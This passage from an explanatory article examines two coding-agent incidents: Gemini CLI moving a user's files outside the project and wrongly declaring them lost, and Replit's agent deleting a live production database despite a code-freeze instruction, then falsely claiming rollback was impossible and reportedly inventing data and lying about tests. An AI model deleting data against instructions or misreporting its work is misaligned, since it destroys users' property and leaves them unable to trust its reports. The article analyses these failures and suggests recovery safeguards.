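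The agent could probably have listed the contents of the location outside the project folder, since it had just sent two commands meant to change things there. If the harness had refused to run the listing command, that would have been a good reason not to move anything there, because the agent would have had no way to confirm that the files arrived.

### The Replit database

The other incident involved Replit, whose coding agent builds and runs software on the company's platform. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that the agent had deleted his company's production database, which held live data. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

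After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the data was gone forever and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

The evidence is stronger for the deletion than for the exchange about the rollback. WinBuzzer reports that Replit's chief executive said the event was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that the company promised better safeguards, which amounts to acknowledging that something serious had happened. WinBuzzer also reports that the data was eventually recovered, but not how. The account of the agent's statement and Lemkin's decision to ignore it comes from Vanlightly's summary of Lemkin's posts.

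If the summary is accurate, the agent was wrong about the platform it was running on. Whether a rollback would work depended on what Replit had saved, which the agent could not learn from the deleted database. It could have looked for a list of saved states or for documentation, or said that it did not know. Trying a rollback was the most direct test, but an agent should not start one on its own. A rollback can also remove changes made since the last saved state, so Lemkin was the right person to decide whether to try it.

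WinBuzzer also reports that the agent had invented data and lied about its tests. The article does not include the session records, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agent ran no tests, misread the results, or overstated them.

### Running commands and knowing their effects

Gemini CLI could create folders and move files, and Replit's agent had enough access to delete a live database. That access did not make their statements about the systems they were working on reliable, because neither agent seems to have found out the relevant fact before stating a conclusion. Gemini CLI had looked for the files in only one part of the disk, so its search could show at most that they were not in that part.

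The theory that training rewards work for looking finished does not explain these statements well, since an agent that declares a catastrophe is not making its work look complete. A simpler explanation is that both agents lacked information and gave a definite answer anyway. Two incidents are too few to establish the cause, but they show that users should be as careful with a confident report of failure as with a confident report of success. Someone who believes files are gone may stop looking for them, or may save new work over deleted data that could still be recovered.

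Vanlightly describes the Gemini CLI case as one in which the agent's assumptions about the files no longer matched the actual files, and doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair. Any repair would start from the same wrong assumptions, as later work does when an agent treats its earlier output as a premise. If an agent wrongly assumes that a folder is on the desktop, its commands to move the files back will refer to that location.

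For this reason, Vanlightly recommends ways to recover that do not depend on the agent. One is journaling, where software records each operation before carrying it out. If the record had included full paths, Gupta could have used it to find where each file was supposed to go, even if the agent had the location wrong. Other ways are stored versions of the data and backups that the agent can read but not change. Lemkin's rollback worked, regardless of what Replit's agent said about it, because Replit had saved an earlier state.

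A journal that recorded only the two dots would have repeated the agent's mistake. Somebody also has to test restoring the backup before an emergency, because otherwise people are only assuming that it works.

### Why two cases give no rate

As with the failures reported on GitHub, nobody knows how many comparable sessions there were, so the two cases can't show how often such failures happen. If an agent lists the parent folder, finds that something is wrong and stops, its user has no incident to report.

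Even the number of failures is uncertain. A count of permanent deletions in the AI Incident Database would include Gupta's files, which apparently still existed. The incident should count as misplaced files or a false report of loss, but the database's description doesn't classify it as either.

One incident is also not enough to rank the products. Gupta concluded in his post that he was ready to pay for Claude because he wanted an AI that did not accidentally delete his files. Several people in the Hacker News discussion replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One said that Claude Sonnet 4 had deleted a whole file when asked to remove a single function from it. Their stories are no better a measure of Claude than Gupta's was of Gemini, because people who had had a similar accident had the most reason to reply.
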